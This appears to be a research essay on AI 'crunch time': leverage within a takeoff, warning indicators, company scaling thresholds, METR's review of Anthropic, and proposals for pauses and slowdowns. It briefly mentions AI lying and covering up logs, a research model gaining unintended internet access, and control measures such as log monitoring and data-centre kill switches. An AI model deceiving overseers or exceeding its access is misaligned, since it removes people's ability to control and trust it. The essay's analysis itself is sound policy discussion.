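Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, included this competition in a model of a funder who can buy research or influence. Influence becomes more expensive as others enter the field. The best plan in their model cuts spending on influence more sharply over time than spending on research, probably because of this rising price.

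Their model can also include a "fire alarm", a period just before AGI when the funder knows it is coming and can spend quickly. If the funder can spend 10% of its money during a six-month alarm, the expected benefit is 36% higher than with no alarm. A one-year alarm in which it can spend 20% raises the benefit by 56%. The exact figures deserve little weight, since a reader pointed out that the value of money after the alarm seemed to depend on the units used to count it. The more interesting result is that the prospect of an alarm made it worth spending more beforehand rather than saving everything for the end.

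In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra says people should use AI labour for protective work as soon as it is good enough, but she expects it to be most useful just before the fastest change. She thinks AI will by then be very good at AI research, so people can use it to fix its own weaknesses, for example by training a model that is much better at defending against pandemics.

Cotra makes an exception for anything that takes years to build, such as stocks of protective equipment. AI might quickly design a better mask, but someone would still have to manufacture billions of them. She also expects AI to be better at writing plans than at carrying them out, because developers can quickly judge whether a plan looks good and use that judgment in training. A project that runs for a year gives feedback much more slowly.

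Even the people who could use AI quickly may not do so. If AI companies' safety plans fail, Cotra thinks the most likely reason is that competition will have kept the companies from redirecting much of their AI labour to safety. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 very capable workers might assign only 100 to safety. Large organisations also find it hard to change direction suddenly. At Open Philanthropy, the funder where Cotra worked at the time, a junior employee usually proposed a grant, and two to four layers of staff then considered it. She doubted this process could handle a decision to spend a billion dollars on automated research.

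Outsiders may also be unable to buy the best AI. A company far ahead of its rivals could keep its strongest systems to itself, or set prices based on what it could gain by using the same chips to build better AI. Cotra suggests that funders hedge against high prices by owning chips or shares in companies that make them. She expects that when crunch time begins, the leading companies will be within about a month of each other and still selling access, but she is very unsure what happens after that. A charity that depends on buying AI labour could therefore have the most influence near the start of crunch time, while the influence of staff at the leading company could keep growing.

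### Arrival dates are a different question

Forethought's research note on timelines, by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, asks whether people have more leverage if advanced AI arrives soon. They compare worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Let *p* be the probability of avoiding an AI takeover and *v* the value of the future if there is none, on a scale where a takeover is worth 0 and the best achievable future is worth 1. The expected value is *pv*, and there are two ways to raise it:

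$$\text{reducing takeover risk: } \Delta p \cdot v \qquad\qquad \text{improving the future: } p \cdot \Delta v$$

The usual argument for concentrating on early arrival considers only Δ*p*. The risk of takeover is higher and fewer people are working on it, so each person can reduce it by more. Taylor and MacAskill point out that this is worth less if the future would go badly for other reasons. They each estimated *v* by multiplying four probabilities, shown here with Taylor's figure first:

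| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tiny group holds nearly all power | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people in power have good values | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| They reflect well and can bargain with others | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| **Value of the future** | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

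Taylor's probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not 0.14, but 2035 still ranks best. An early arrival makes it easier for a few people to seize power, while a late one gives authoritarian governments, especially China's, more influence. One reader complained that the note hardly explained why the United States would lose its lead.

On these estimates, preventing a takeover is worth roughly 30 to 50% more if AI arrives in 2035 than if it arrives in 2027. Someone who could reduce the risk by one percentage point if AI arrives in 2035 should therefore concentrate on the 2027 scenario only if they could reduce the risk by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in it. Taylor and MacAskill think experienced researchers and policymakers can plausibly achieve this larger reduction, because they can start immediately and skilled people would be scarce. Funders probably can't, since it is hard to spend tens of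 billions of dollars well in a year or two. With more time, they could build new organisations, and perhaps hire many AI researchers during a slower takeoff. For work on improving the future rather than preventing a takeover, Taylor and MacAskill tentatively favour even later dates, because humanity is then more likely to avoid a takeover.

Taylor and MacAskill say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have changed the order. A comment on *broad timelines* gives a separate reason to prefer short-timeline work: it usually stays useful if AI takes longer, while work aimed at a late arrival is less useful if AI comes soon.

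The note compares possible arrival dates, not moments within one takeoff. It may help someone decide whether to focus on arrival in 2027 or 2035, but not whether to act a year before AI research is fully automated or a month after.

tlevin (2026), in *Timelines to what?*, comes closer to that question by dividing the future into calendar periods. The shares of importance come from Greenblatt, and tlevin then adjusts them for leverage:

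| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage multiplier | Share after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

tlevin applies this to someone considering a two-year master's degree from January 2027 that would make them 40% more effective until the end of 2036. Up to then, going straight to work lets them contribute in periods worth 60 points of importance, while studying first gives 1.4 × 45 = 63, so the degree narrowly wins. After the adjustment, going straight to work wins by 87 to 60.

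The multipliers are rough guesses adapted from a survey about a slightly different question, and tlevin says they may be completely wrong. If the other multipliers stay the same, the period before 2029 has the largest share as long as its multiplier is above about 1.7. But the multipliers describe worlds in which AI arrives early or late, and tlevin applies them to calendar periods. The resulting shares don't show when leverage would peak within a particular takeoff.

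### When the peaks come apart

Suppose a takeoff lasts five years (all figures here are invented). The risk is highest in the last year, but companies and governments make nearly half of the important decisions in year three, when they choose how to build the critical systems and who may inspect them.

| Year | Share of total risk | Usefulness of a team's work | Decisions open at start of year | Leverage |
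|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1 | 100% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 3% | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |
| 3 | 10% | 4 | 75% | 3.0 |
| 4 | 25% | 6 | 30% | 1.8 |
| 5 | 60% | 8 | 10% | 0.8 |

If crunch time means a concentration of decisions that people can still influence, it would be year three. Many people would probably apply the term to year five, the most dangerous year, but a team that saved its effort until then would achieve about a quarter of what it could have achieved in year three. Its work would still be almost as valuable as in year one, because better tools would make up for most of the lost opportunities. Measured against year one, people would therefore never lose most of their influence within the five years, even though it would fall by nearly three-quarters between years three and five.

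If 75% of the decisions stayed open until the end, leverage would rise to 6 in year five, and the two peaks would coincide, as people usually assume. Which case is more likely depends on how early companies and governments commit themselves, as well as on improvements in tools.

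## Whether anyone could tell that the window had opened

If nobody can tell that crunch time has begun, it can't prompt anyone to change what they are doing. Someone tracking the probability that it has begun would drop everything else if their estimate jumped from 5% to 65% in a week. If the estimate instead hovered near 48% for years, there would never be an obvious day to do so.

Raising the estimated probability that crunch time has begun from 5% to 65% takes evidence about 35 times as likely if it has begun as if it hasn't. Smooth progress mostly provides weaker evidence, such as a slightly better model or a project that finishes early. If each new piece were 1.2 times as likely in crunch time, the increase would take about 20 independent pieces. At one a month, a year-long crunch time would end before enough evidence had arrived. The estimate could also stay near 48% forever if every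 new result is about as likely in an ordinary busy year as in a decisive one.

### Where to draw the line

Even someone who could read every AI company's records would have to decide how much acceleration counts as crunch time, because no point stands out on a smooth curve. In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) says she had defined AI research as fully automated once the leading company could fire all its technical staff and see progress slow by less than 25%, a figure she calls "pretty arbitrary". She adds that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast.

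People also get used to each step. They compare a new model with the one from last month, not with the models of five years ago, so a long series of small changes may never include one that seems alarming.

The start of crunch time can be vague and still have clear cases on either side. Crunch time, in Cotra's sense, plainly hasn't begun when AI speeds up AI research by 5%, and plainly has when the speedup is tenfold. The vagueness is a problem only if the unclear period takes up much of the time available.

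It could if progress accelerates. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) starts from METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. That doubling took about a year's worth of progress. If the acceleration is smooth, the speed should double again within six months, then three months, then six weeks. As on Christiano's smooth path, these intervals add up to about a year. Cotra calls the extrapolation naive because software would eventually reach its limits, but she expects those limits to be very far away.

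Suppose everyone agrees that a twofold speed-up is borderline and a fourfold one is clear. On this extrapolation, the borderline period lasts six months, and another six months remain after it. Someone who waits for a clear case therefore uses up half of the time that was left when the borderline period began.

### The fire-alarm argument

In 2017 Yudkowsky argued that there would be no fire alarm for AGI. He began with a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley had students complete questionnaires while smoke filled the room. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, while those sitting with two actors who ignored it reported it only 10% of the time. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reacted even when the smoke made them cough. Each student tried to look calm while checking how worried the others were.

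A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door. It works because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish by leaving. Yudkowsky expected AI to produce plenty of smoke but no alarm, for three reasons:

- **Only the people at the front can see what is coming.** In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw one. Everyone further from the work would be more surprised still.
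- **Experts judge by how hard their own work feels.** It always feels hard, because companies pay them to do what isn't yet easy.
- **People can explain each achievement away.** The first impressive tasks that machines manage tend to be those that needed less intelligence than people thought. When a computer won at chess, people learned something about AI but also that chess was easier than it looked.

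He concluded that people who wait for an agreed sign before starting work will wait until it is too late to help much.

Stein-Perlman expected more warning, writing in 2023 that people would be able to predict crunch time fairly well about a year ahead by noticing that AI systems had nearly dangerous abilities. Someone replied that crunch time had already begun and asked which of his predictors had yet to be triggered. Shlegeris has suggested that roughly human-level AI might itself be a fire alarm for superintelligence, if it exists for a few years first. AI companies' employees would certainly notice it, and so would most other people.

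Yudkowsky and Stein-Perlman could both be right, because Yudkowsky was writing about what everybody accepts and Stein-Perlman about what an attentive person can predict. Continuous progress helps Stein-Perlman's case, since a nearly dangerous system has to come before a dangerous one. But faster progress shortens the notice, and a 2023 estimate of one year's notice didn't allow for that.

### What people could watch

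Cotra told 80,000 Hours that a good indicator has to be early enough to act on and hard to dismiss as unrealistic. Few indicators are both. Benchmark scores are the easiest to collect but the least informative. At the other extreme, a company might notice that it is discovering insights faster than it used to, which she calls a "very late but also very clear signal". Between these are surveys and trials of how much AI speeds up staff, and records of how much work AI does without people.

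**Benchmark scores.** Cotra doubts that benchmarks alone will lead anyone to sound the alarm, because once AI systems reach the maximum score on one set of tests, researchers write a harder one. A perfect score on today's tests wouldn't convince her that a system could take over the world. Tests also can't distinguish between strong models that score near the maximum. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the recent doubling time, that range spans nearly 16 months of progress, longer than Cotra's entire expected crunch time.

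Asking staff how much AI speeds them up is easy but unreliable. In a METR trial in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. AI has improved a great deal since, so the slowdown is out of date, but the programmers' misjudgment is still a reason to be cautious about self-reports. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size, the way Anthropic framed the survey and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

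Even an accurate figure for staff would say little by itself about the speed of AI progress. Let *s* be the rate at which better software improves AI and *c* the rate at which more computing power does, so that the total is *s* + *c*. For better software to double this total without help from extra chips, software has to improve at a rate of 2(*s* + *c*) − *c*, which is

$$2 + \frac{c}{s}$$

times its old rate. If software and computing power contribute equally, software must improve three times as fast. In her essay on acceleration, Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments are about equally important to research. Tripling the output of research with the same chips then takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find, she guesses that Anthropic's researchers would need to be about ten times as fast for overall progress to double. Staff at Anthropic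 informally report about twelve times.

By the same assumptions, doubling the speed of the staff would speed up AI progress by only about 20%. Someone who reads "twice as productive" as "twice the progress" would therefore warn much too early that the window had opened, but people who have learned to discount such figures might ignore a reported tenfold gain in productivity.

Cotra would like to know what fraction of a company's code changes are both mostly written and mostly reviewed by AI. This would show how capable the AI is and how much the company trusts it. Very fast progress also requires AI to take over most approval and management, because otherwise people would slow it down. But a company could raise this fraction by becoming careless, or keep it low by insisting on human review that its AI no longer needs.

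The amount of code engineers produce is also hard to interpret. Kwa, one of the researchers behind METR's time horizons, has tried to use the eightfold rise in code merged by Anthropic's engineers to estimate how much research has sped up. If coding used to take half of their time and the rest of their work can't go any faster, even instant coding would only double what they produce. An eightfold rise therefore means either that AI has sped up the other work too or that much of the extra code is worth little. One reader favoured the second explanation, saying that teams could now test more product ideas but found good ones about as often as before. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

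**New algorithmic insights.** A faster rate of discovery is the best of these signals because it measures research progress directly, while the other three are only indirect evidence of it. Measuring that rate still requires a way to compare small improvements with deep ones, and a company that has hired more people or bought more chips would discover more without any help from AI. The signal also comes late, because by the time better models confirm that research has sped up, the company has already done the research that produced them.

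### Who gets to see the evidence

Companies are less willing to publish a signal the more informative it is. They release benchmark scores with each product, but Cotra points out that a dangerous acceleration could come from a model that only the company's own staff use. She wants companies to publish their highest internal scores on a fixed schedule, such as every three months, whether or not they are launching a product. She also wants them to report internal trials, surveys, the share of code that AI writes and reviews, and the most worrying cases of AI misbehaviour inside the company.

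Companies have reasons to resist disclosure. If a company reveals that it is gaining insights unusually fast, competitors will try to find out how. Revealing slow progress may discourage investors, and reports that its AI lied and covered up the logs would embarrass the company. A third party could combine the companies' figures and publish only an industry total, but there are so few companies that people could often guess each one's figures.

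Governments could demand the data in confidence. Wiblin recalls that an Australian agency where he once worked could compel almost any company to hand over documents. Cotra prefers publication, because an office with ten or even fifty staff would struggle to interpret the evidence quickly and persuade anyone to act on it. Nobody yet knows exactly which figures matter, so she wants many outside experts to argue about them. She compares the alarm she has in mind to the weeks of public discussion that ended Joe Biden's campaign after his poor debate performance in 2024. A small group with official authority could hardly have done the same. She says it would help if a known sceptic such as Arvind Narayanan changed his mind after seeing the data.

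Cotra thinks staff might also leak the news, but doubts that rumours at parties in San Francisco would persuade officials in Washington or Brussels to do anything costly. The state laws she mentions, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both focus on transparency, including whistleblower protection.

METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026 was a partial test of these ideas. METR saw internal data that no outsider had seen before and was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. But outsiders couldn't check those conclusions because some of the evidence was redacted. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about what it meant.

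According to Mowshowitz, someone looking only at released models could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a one-off step and that the rate of progress hadn't otherwise changed. That explanation no longer fits once the private data on unreleased models is included. He relays a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress should subpoena the rest of the private data.

### Company thresholds

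The nearest thing to an official alarm is a threshold in a company's safety policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has a threshold for automated AI research that the company can cross in two ways:

- **Substitution.** Its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost.
- **Dramatic acceleration.** The company observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without much help from AI, and also twice as fast as the fastest extended progress it saw before AI contributed much. It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still more acceleration.

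Extended progress means progress over at least three generations of models. Doubling means two years of progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and at double speed it would be 81-fold.

Anthropic has changed this threshold several times. The policy page, Anthropic (2026), records that in March 2025 the company split it into a lower level, the ability to automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and a higher level, dramatic acceleration. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the lower level, but admitted that this was becoming hard to establish with confidence and that it had relied on more subjective judgment than it wanted. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy. The July version has no threshold for entry-level work, although Anthropic writes in it that adding earlier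 or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible.

The main judgments of 2026 followed quickly on one another at the end. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces the last few through the documents that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public:

| Date in 2026 | Judgment |
|---|---|
| 10 February | Anthropic finds Opus 4.6 below the old entry-level threshold. |
| 2 April | Anthropic clarifies that doubling refers to AI progress, not to researchers' productivity. |
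| 8 May | METR finds that the February risk report doesn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. |
| August | Anthropic's next risk report puts the acceleration at less than a factor of two. |
| 2 November | Anthropic tells investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. |
| 5 November | METR finds it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July. |
| 9 November | Anthropic judges that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, doesn't meet the threshold, but calls this uncertain. |
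| 10 November | Anthropic tells investors that it has met the threshold, based on future models and its overall rate of progress. |

The judgments of 9 and 10 November don't contradict each other, since the first covers only Claude Mythos 5.2, while the second rests on Anthropic's forecast for its research as a whole. Anthropic could make the forward-looking judgment because its policy uses the word "expect". Waiting for observed results would have meant relying on what the company calls "lagging indicators". But the filing doesn't identify the future models, the size of the expected acceleration or its date, and METR had to leave Anthropic's forecasts out of its public report. Outsiders can therefore see that the policy's warning has been triggered, but they have little means of checking whether it should have been.

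The available measurements are also too imprecise to show whether progress has reached the threshold of twice its earlier speed. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports METR's main estimate that Anthropic's progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. That lower figure may mean that earlier scores understated Anthropic's progress, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do.

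The August report shows how much can depend on a small difference. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. But Zinner reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from figures in the private version. The public statement that it was less than two was therefore correct by only 1.5%. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic hadn't yet crossed the threshold in July. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded in early November that it had.

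The cause of the acceleration is uncertain too. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up but thinks other factors had a larger role in late 2025. A company could therefore double its rate of progress and still be unsure for months whether AI was the cause, as the second half of its own definition requires.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote similar thresholds into their 2025 policies but set them at different points. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 had a "High" level, at which AI helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. Its "Critical" level required either a superhuman AI research scientist, which OpenAI called a leading indicator, or a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months, which it called a lagging indicator. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 had one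 level for AI that had substantially accelerated AI progress and another for AI that could do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a similar cost. A company whose rate of progress had tripled would be past Anthropic's threshold but well short of OpenAI's fivefold one. The public can't get a single warning from these policies unless the companies agree on a definition.

Crossing a threshold also has to trigger some action. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's original policy promised a pause if the company couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next level. Its current plans at this threshold include logging all critical AI development, having AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour, and publishing risk reports for outside review. Anthropic recommends stronger measures for the whole industry but says it can't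 commit to them alone. Zinner found no announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages that it had met the threshold, and the public learned of it from a document for investors.

### Did anyone hear the alarm?

METR's report persuaded some people that crunch time had arrived. In *Crunch time is now more than ever*, Häggström (2026) called for an emergency stop almost immediately. He quotes Shlegeris, who gave a one-in-three chance that AI companies would build superintelligence within a year. Cotra called the report the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15 to 30% in 2026, so even a specialist was surprised.

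*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects many forecasts that had moved closer, but it also devotes a section to the many sceptics who were unmoved. Much as Yudkowsky predicted, the signs became strong enough to alarm specialists but could still be disputed. He was too pessimistic, though, about how far embarrassment would keep people quiet. Respected researchers now say publicly that superintelligence may be a year away, and companies put related warnings in legal documents. He had allowed that this might happen, but only very near the end.

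Stein-Perlman's expectation of a year's notice was less accurate. The clearest early warning came in February, when Anthropic admitted that it could no longer easily rule out the lower threshold, nine months before it said it had met the current one. Few people outside the field would have recognised that admission as a warning. METR dates the faster progress to October 2025 but published its estimate thirteen months later. Anthropic told investors that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards.

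### Too early or too late

Anyone deciding whether to act on an uncertain signal has to compare two mistakes. Let *E* be the cost of acting as if crunch time had begun when it hasn't, and *M* the cost of failing to act when it has. Acting is better on average when the probability *p* that it has begun satisfies

$$p > \frac{E}{E+M}$$

If missing crunch time is three times as bad as a false alarm, acting makes sense when the probability of crunch time is above 25%. Someone whose estimate is stuck at 48% should act if missing it would be at least 9% worse than a false alarm. They can therefore decide about each possible step separately, even if their estimate never moves. A low probability is enough to justify writing a plan or arranging access to computing power, because little is lost if the alarm is false. Leaving a degree or abandoning a five-year project requires a higher probability.

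False alarms do lasting harm. People who believe that only months remain stop doing slow work, such as building stockpiles or training new researchers, that would be valuable if they had years. People who raise false alarms also lose credibility. Some people interested in AI risk said in 2023 that crunch time had begun, and others said so in spring 2026 and again that November. If each false alarm made a fifth of the remaining audience stop listening, only about half would still respond after three.

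A late alarm does more harm if the window is short. On Cotra's extrapolation, waiting for an outside review as slow as METR's would use up the entire remaining year. If the window lasts ten years, a one-year delay would do much less harm and may be worth accepting to avoid a false alarm. How long to wait for better evidence therefore depends on the expected length of the window, which is disputed.

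An individual can act on a private estimate of 48%, but a government that wants companies to accept large losses needs evidence it can show to the people who will object. In November 2026, much of that evidence was still confidential.

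## Whether the window can be lengthened by choice

Cotra forecasts a takeoff lasting about a year if nobody deliberately slows AI development. If companies or governments did slow it, the same decisions could be spread over a longer period, which might prevent a crunch time that would otherwise occur.

People who disagree about nearly everything else in AI may want a similar pace. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra says that people worried about catastrophe expect AI to overturn society in between a week and five years, but want that to take about ten years. People who want faster progress expect AI to spread far more slowly, and would like that to take 35 years.

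### The case for starting early

In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that many people at the company thought the safest combination was AGI arriving soon and a slow takeoff afterwards. Two writers with no connection to OpenAI set out the best case they could for this view in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, although neither was fully convinced by it. It has four premises:

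1. A slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a fast one with jumps. Safety work has time to keep up, and developers can use each generation of AI to help align the next.
2. Such a takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon. Only a few companies are at the frontier, so they can coordinate more easily, and there is little spare computing power to cause a sudden jump.
3. Time during takeoff is worth more than time before it, because researchers can experiment on powerful systems and governments tend to regulate what they can already see.
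4. People can get through a takeoff of this kind safely. The leading companies can slow down when tests reveal a danger, and AI can help with alignment.

If all four are true, a leading company might make the transition safer by hurrying now, so that progress is slower later. It should also release its systems so that society can adapt to each one.

The second premise is the most doubtful. One reader objected that takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology, so a company can bring AGI closer but can't choose a slow takeoff. The advantage in coordination has also shrunk. When the two writers made their case, all the frontier companies were Western, but in August 2026 Kokotajlo told Lawfare's podcast that the American lead over China was only about six months. Hurrying to use up spare computing power also achieves little if companies keep adding more as fast as they can. In early 2024 a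 critic argued that Altman's chip-making ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety strategy.

The fourth premise relies on AI being good at safety research, which is doubtful for now because Claude Fable 5 is poor at judging safety proposals.

By late 2026 OpenAI was supporting ways to slow AI down. According to Kokotajlo, about 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed a petition saying that the government should be able to slow AI development and coordinate this with other governments, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes Anthropic's statement that its chief executive and several co-founders had signed. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI also echoed Anthropic's call for guardrails in November. This isn't a complete reversal, since Altman and two colleagues had suggested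 in 2023 that developers might agree to limit how much frontier AI improves each year.

### What builds up during a pause

An overhang is a stock of unused computing power or ideas that lets AI progress jump once developers start using it. A pause can create one by stopping some of the work while the rest continues. For example, if governments ban large training runs but factories keep making chips, the first run after the ban can be much larger than the last one before it.

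Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much computing power would make AI research about three times as fast. Suppose a takeoff would last a time *T* with today's computing power, and that computing power has grown by a factor *K* before it begins. On his guess, it would then last about

$$T' = \frac{T}{K^{0.5}}$$

If developers paused for a year just before a 12-month takeoff, and computing power tripled during the pause, the takeoff would last about seven months. Superintelligence would arrive seven months later than without the pause, but people would have five fewer months with the most capable systems. The pause would be worthwhile if each of its twelve months was worth more than about 0.4 months of takeoff. One reader of the case for starting early thought that time during takeoff was ten times as valuable for alignment research as time beforehand, which would make this pause harmful.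 But that ratio is probably too high for a pause just before takeoff, because researchers would already have nearly dangerous systems to study.

A pause that also stopped the production of chips would leave a much smaller overhang. Ideas are harder to stop, because researchers can keep thinking of better algorithms even if they aren't allowed to use them in large training runs.

Cotra would rather stretch a one-year transition over ten years or more in small steps than have a long pause followed by a restart. Small steps leave less of an overhang and give people time to get used to each level of ability before the next. If a ten-year transition involved the same decisions as a one-year transition, people would face a tenth as many each year. The longer transition would also leave more time for elections and lawmaking, which don't speed up with AI.

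### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for a slower transition is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. It recommends, year by year, what governments should do. In its scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but an agreement between the United States and China delays it until 2040. In an interview described by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo summarises this "Plan A" as four principles: buy time, make AI research completely transparent, let other companies and countries catch up, and keep the progress reversible.

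Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes how the two governments would control AI through its chips. They would send all new chips to data centres that both sides could inspect, and could use sales records to find an estimated 98.5% of existing chips. Data centres used for research would publish everything they did. Those that served customers would keep their work private, but slow connections between their chips would make them very inefficient for training.

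Both countries would raise a shared limit on AI capability at the same rate until the mid-2030s, then hold it at about the level of the best human experts. They would keep these AIs in secure data centres and use them to work on alignment. If alignment was still unsolved in 2040, the pause could continue.

The paper argues against going much more slowly than this, because arms-control agreements often collapse within a few decades. It also estimates that a country that had hidden the remaining 1.5% of its chips could use them to build superintelligence in a little over a decade. In the long run, better hardware might let small groups train dangerous AI.

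Even this slower transition would be very fast by historical standards. In the scenario, governments limit economic growth to one doubling a year, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036–37. So decisions about income, work and political power would still come very quickly, even if the most dangerous decisions about AI were spread over ten years.

The main criticism is about overhang. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that Plan A pauses software progress while computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Companies would also have published many algorithms that they weren't allowed to use, and a country that broke the agreement could start using them at once. Forethought says the AI Futures Project expects each tenfold increase in computing power to make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, which is more than Kokotajlo's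 rough figure of three. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would shrink as follows:

| Agreement collapses in | Computing power compared with 2030 | Length at five times per tenfold | Length at about three times per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | about 2 weeks | about 5 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | about 14 hours | about 4 days |

The AI Futures Project proposes that the new data centres built under an agreement between the United States and China be easy to destroy. Each country would have kill switches for the other's new data centres. As a further safeguard, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China would build its own in Canada. If the agreement broke down, both countries would lose the computing power they had added since it began.

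Forethought doubts that governments would go through with destroying a cheat's data centres. Nuclear deterrence works because neither side wants to provoke retaliation, but in Plan A the same fear would discourage a government from attacking. To prevent a quick recovery, it would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy, and a few days of hesitation could be too long. Forethought suggests starting with a limit on chips and letting software improve slowly, because it would be easier to add chips later than to destroy them. The risks are that software is easier to steal and that progress through software may produce AI whose reasoning is harder to read. Forethought is nevertheless sympathetic to Plan A and agrees that AI progress will have to slow down at some point.

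Other critics question the plan's politics. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought a government worried enough to make such an agreement would simply take over the AI companies. Richard Ngo objected that describing AI as a race with China encourages people to race. Kokotajlo concedes that Ngo may be right, and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. In August he put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 18%, and he thinks it would still carry roughly a 15% risk of total catastrophe.

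Plan A would also create its own crunch time. It would spread the important decisions within the takeoff over a decade, but only if an American president chose to seek the agreement in 2028 or 2029. That choice could matter more than any later one. If the agreement collapsed, people could face a far shorter window than the one they had avoided.

### The slowdowns of 2026

Companies have already slowed some of their work voluntarily. Axios reported OpenAI's first pause in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026), and OpenAI described its second in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, described his company's measures in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

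| Company and date | Work affected | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Began after a research model gained limited internet access |
| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, to improve security and alignment |
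| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Use of new frontier models to improve future ones | A 14-day wait after training each model, as an experiment |

Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns from vast amounts of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the delay, which he calls "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A sceptical commenter asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have used its chips for later stages of training anyway.

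The AI Futures Project modelled how much the delay would slow AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a median slowdown of only two to three days before dangerous capabilities arrive, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The effect is small because the delay stops only one part of the work. Anthropic's researchers can keep running experiments and improving their methods, so the model they start in January will benefit from six more weeks of ideas. They lose the help a newer model would have given them in the meantime. If that model would have made their research 6% faster for six weeks, the delay sets them back about two and a half days. A delay in training therefore creates a small overhang of ideas, which the company uses up when training begins. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*,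 annawang (2026) prefers restricting how companies use new models, partly for this reason.

Anthropic's 14-day wait is a restriction of this kind. Lifland estimates that if the company kept it up throughout takeoff, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four. He estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require at first, would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

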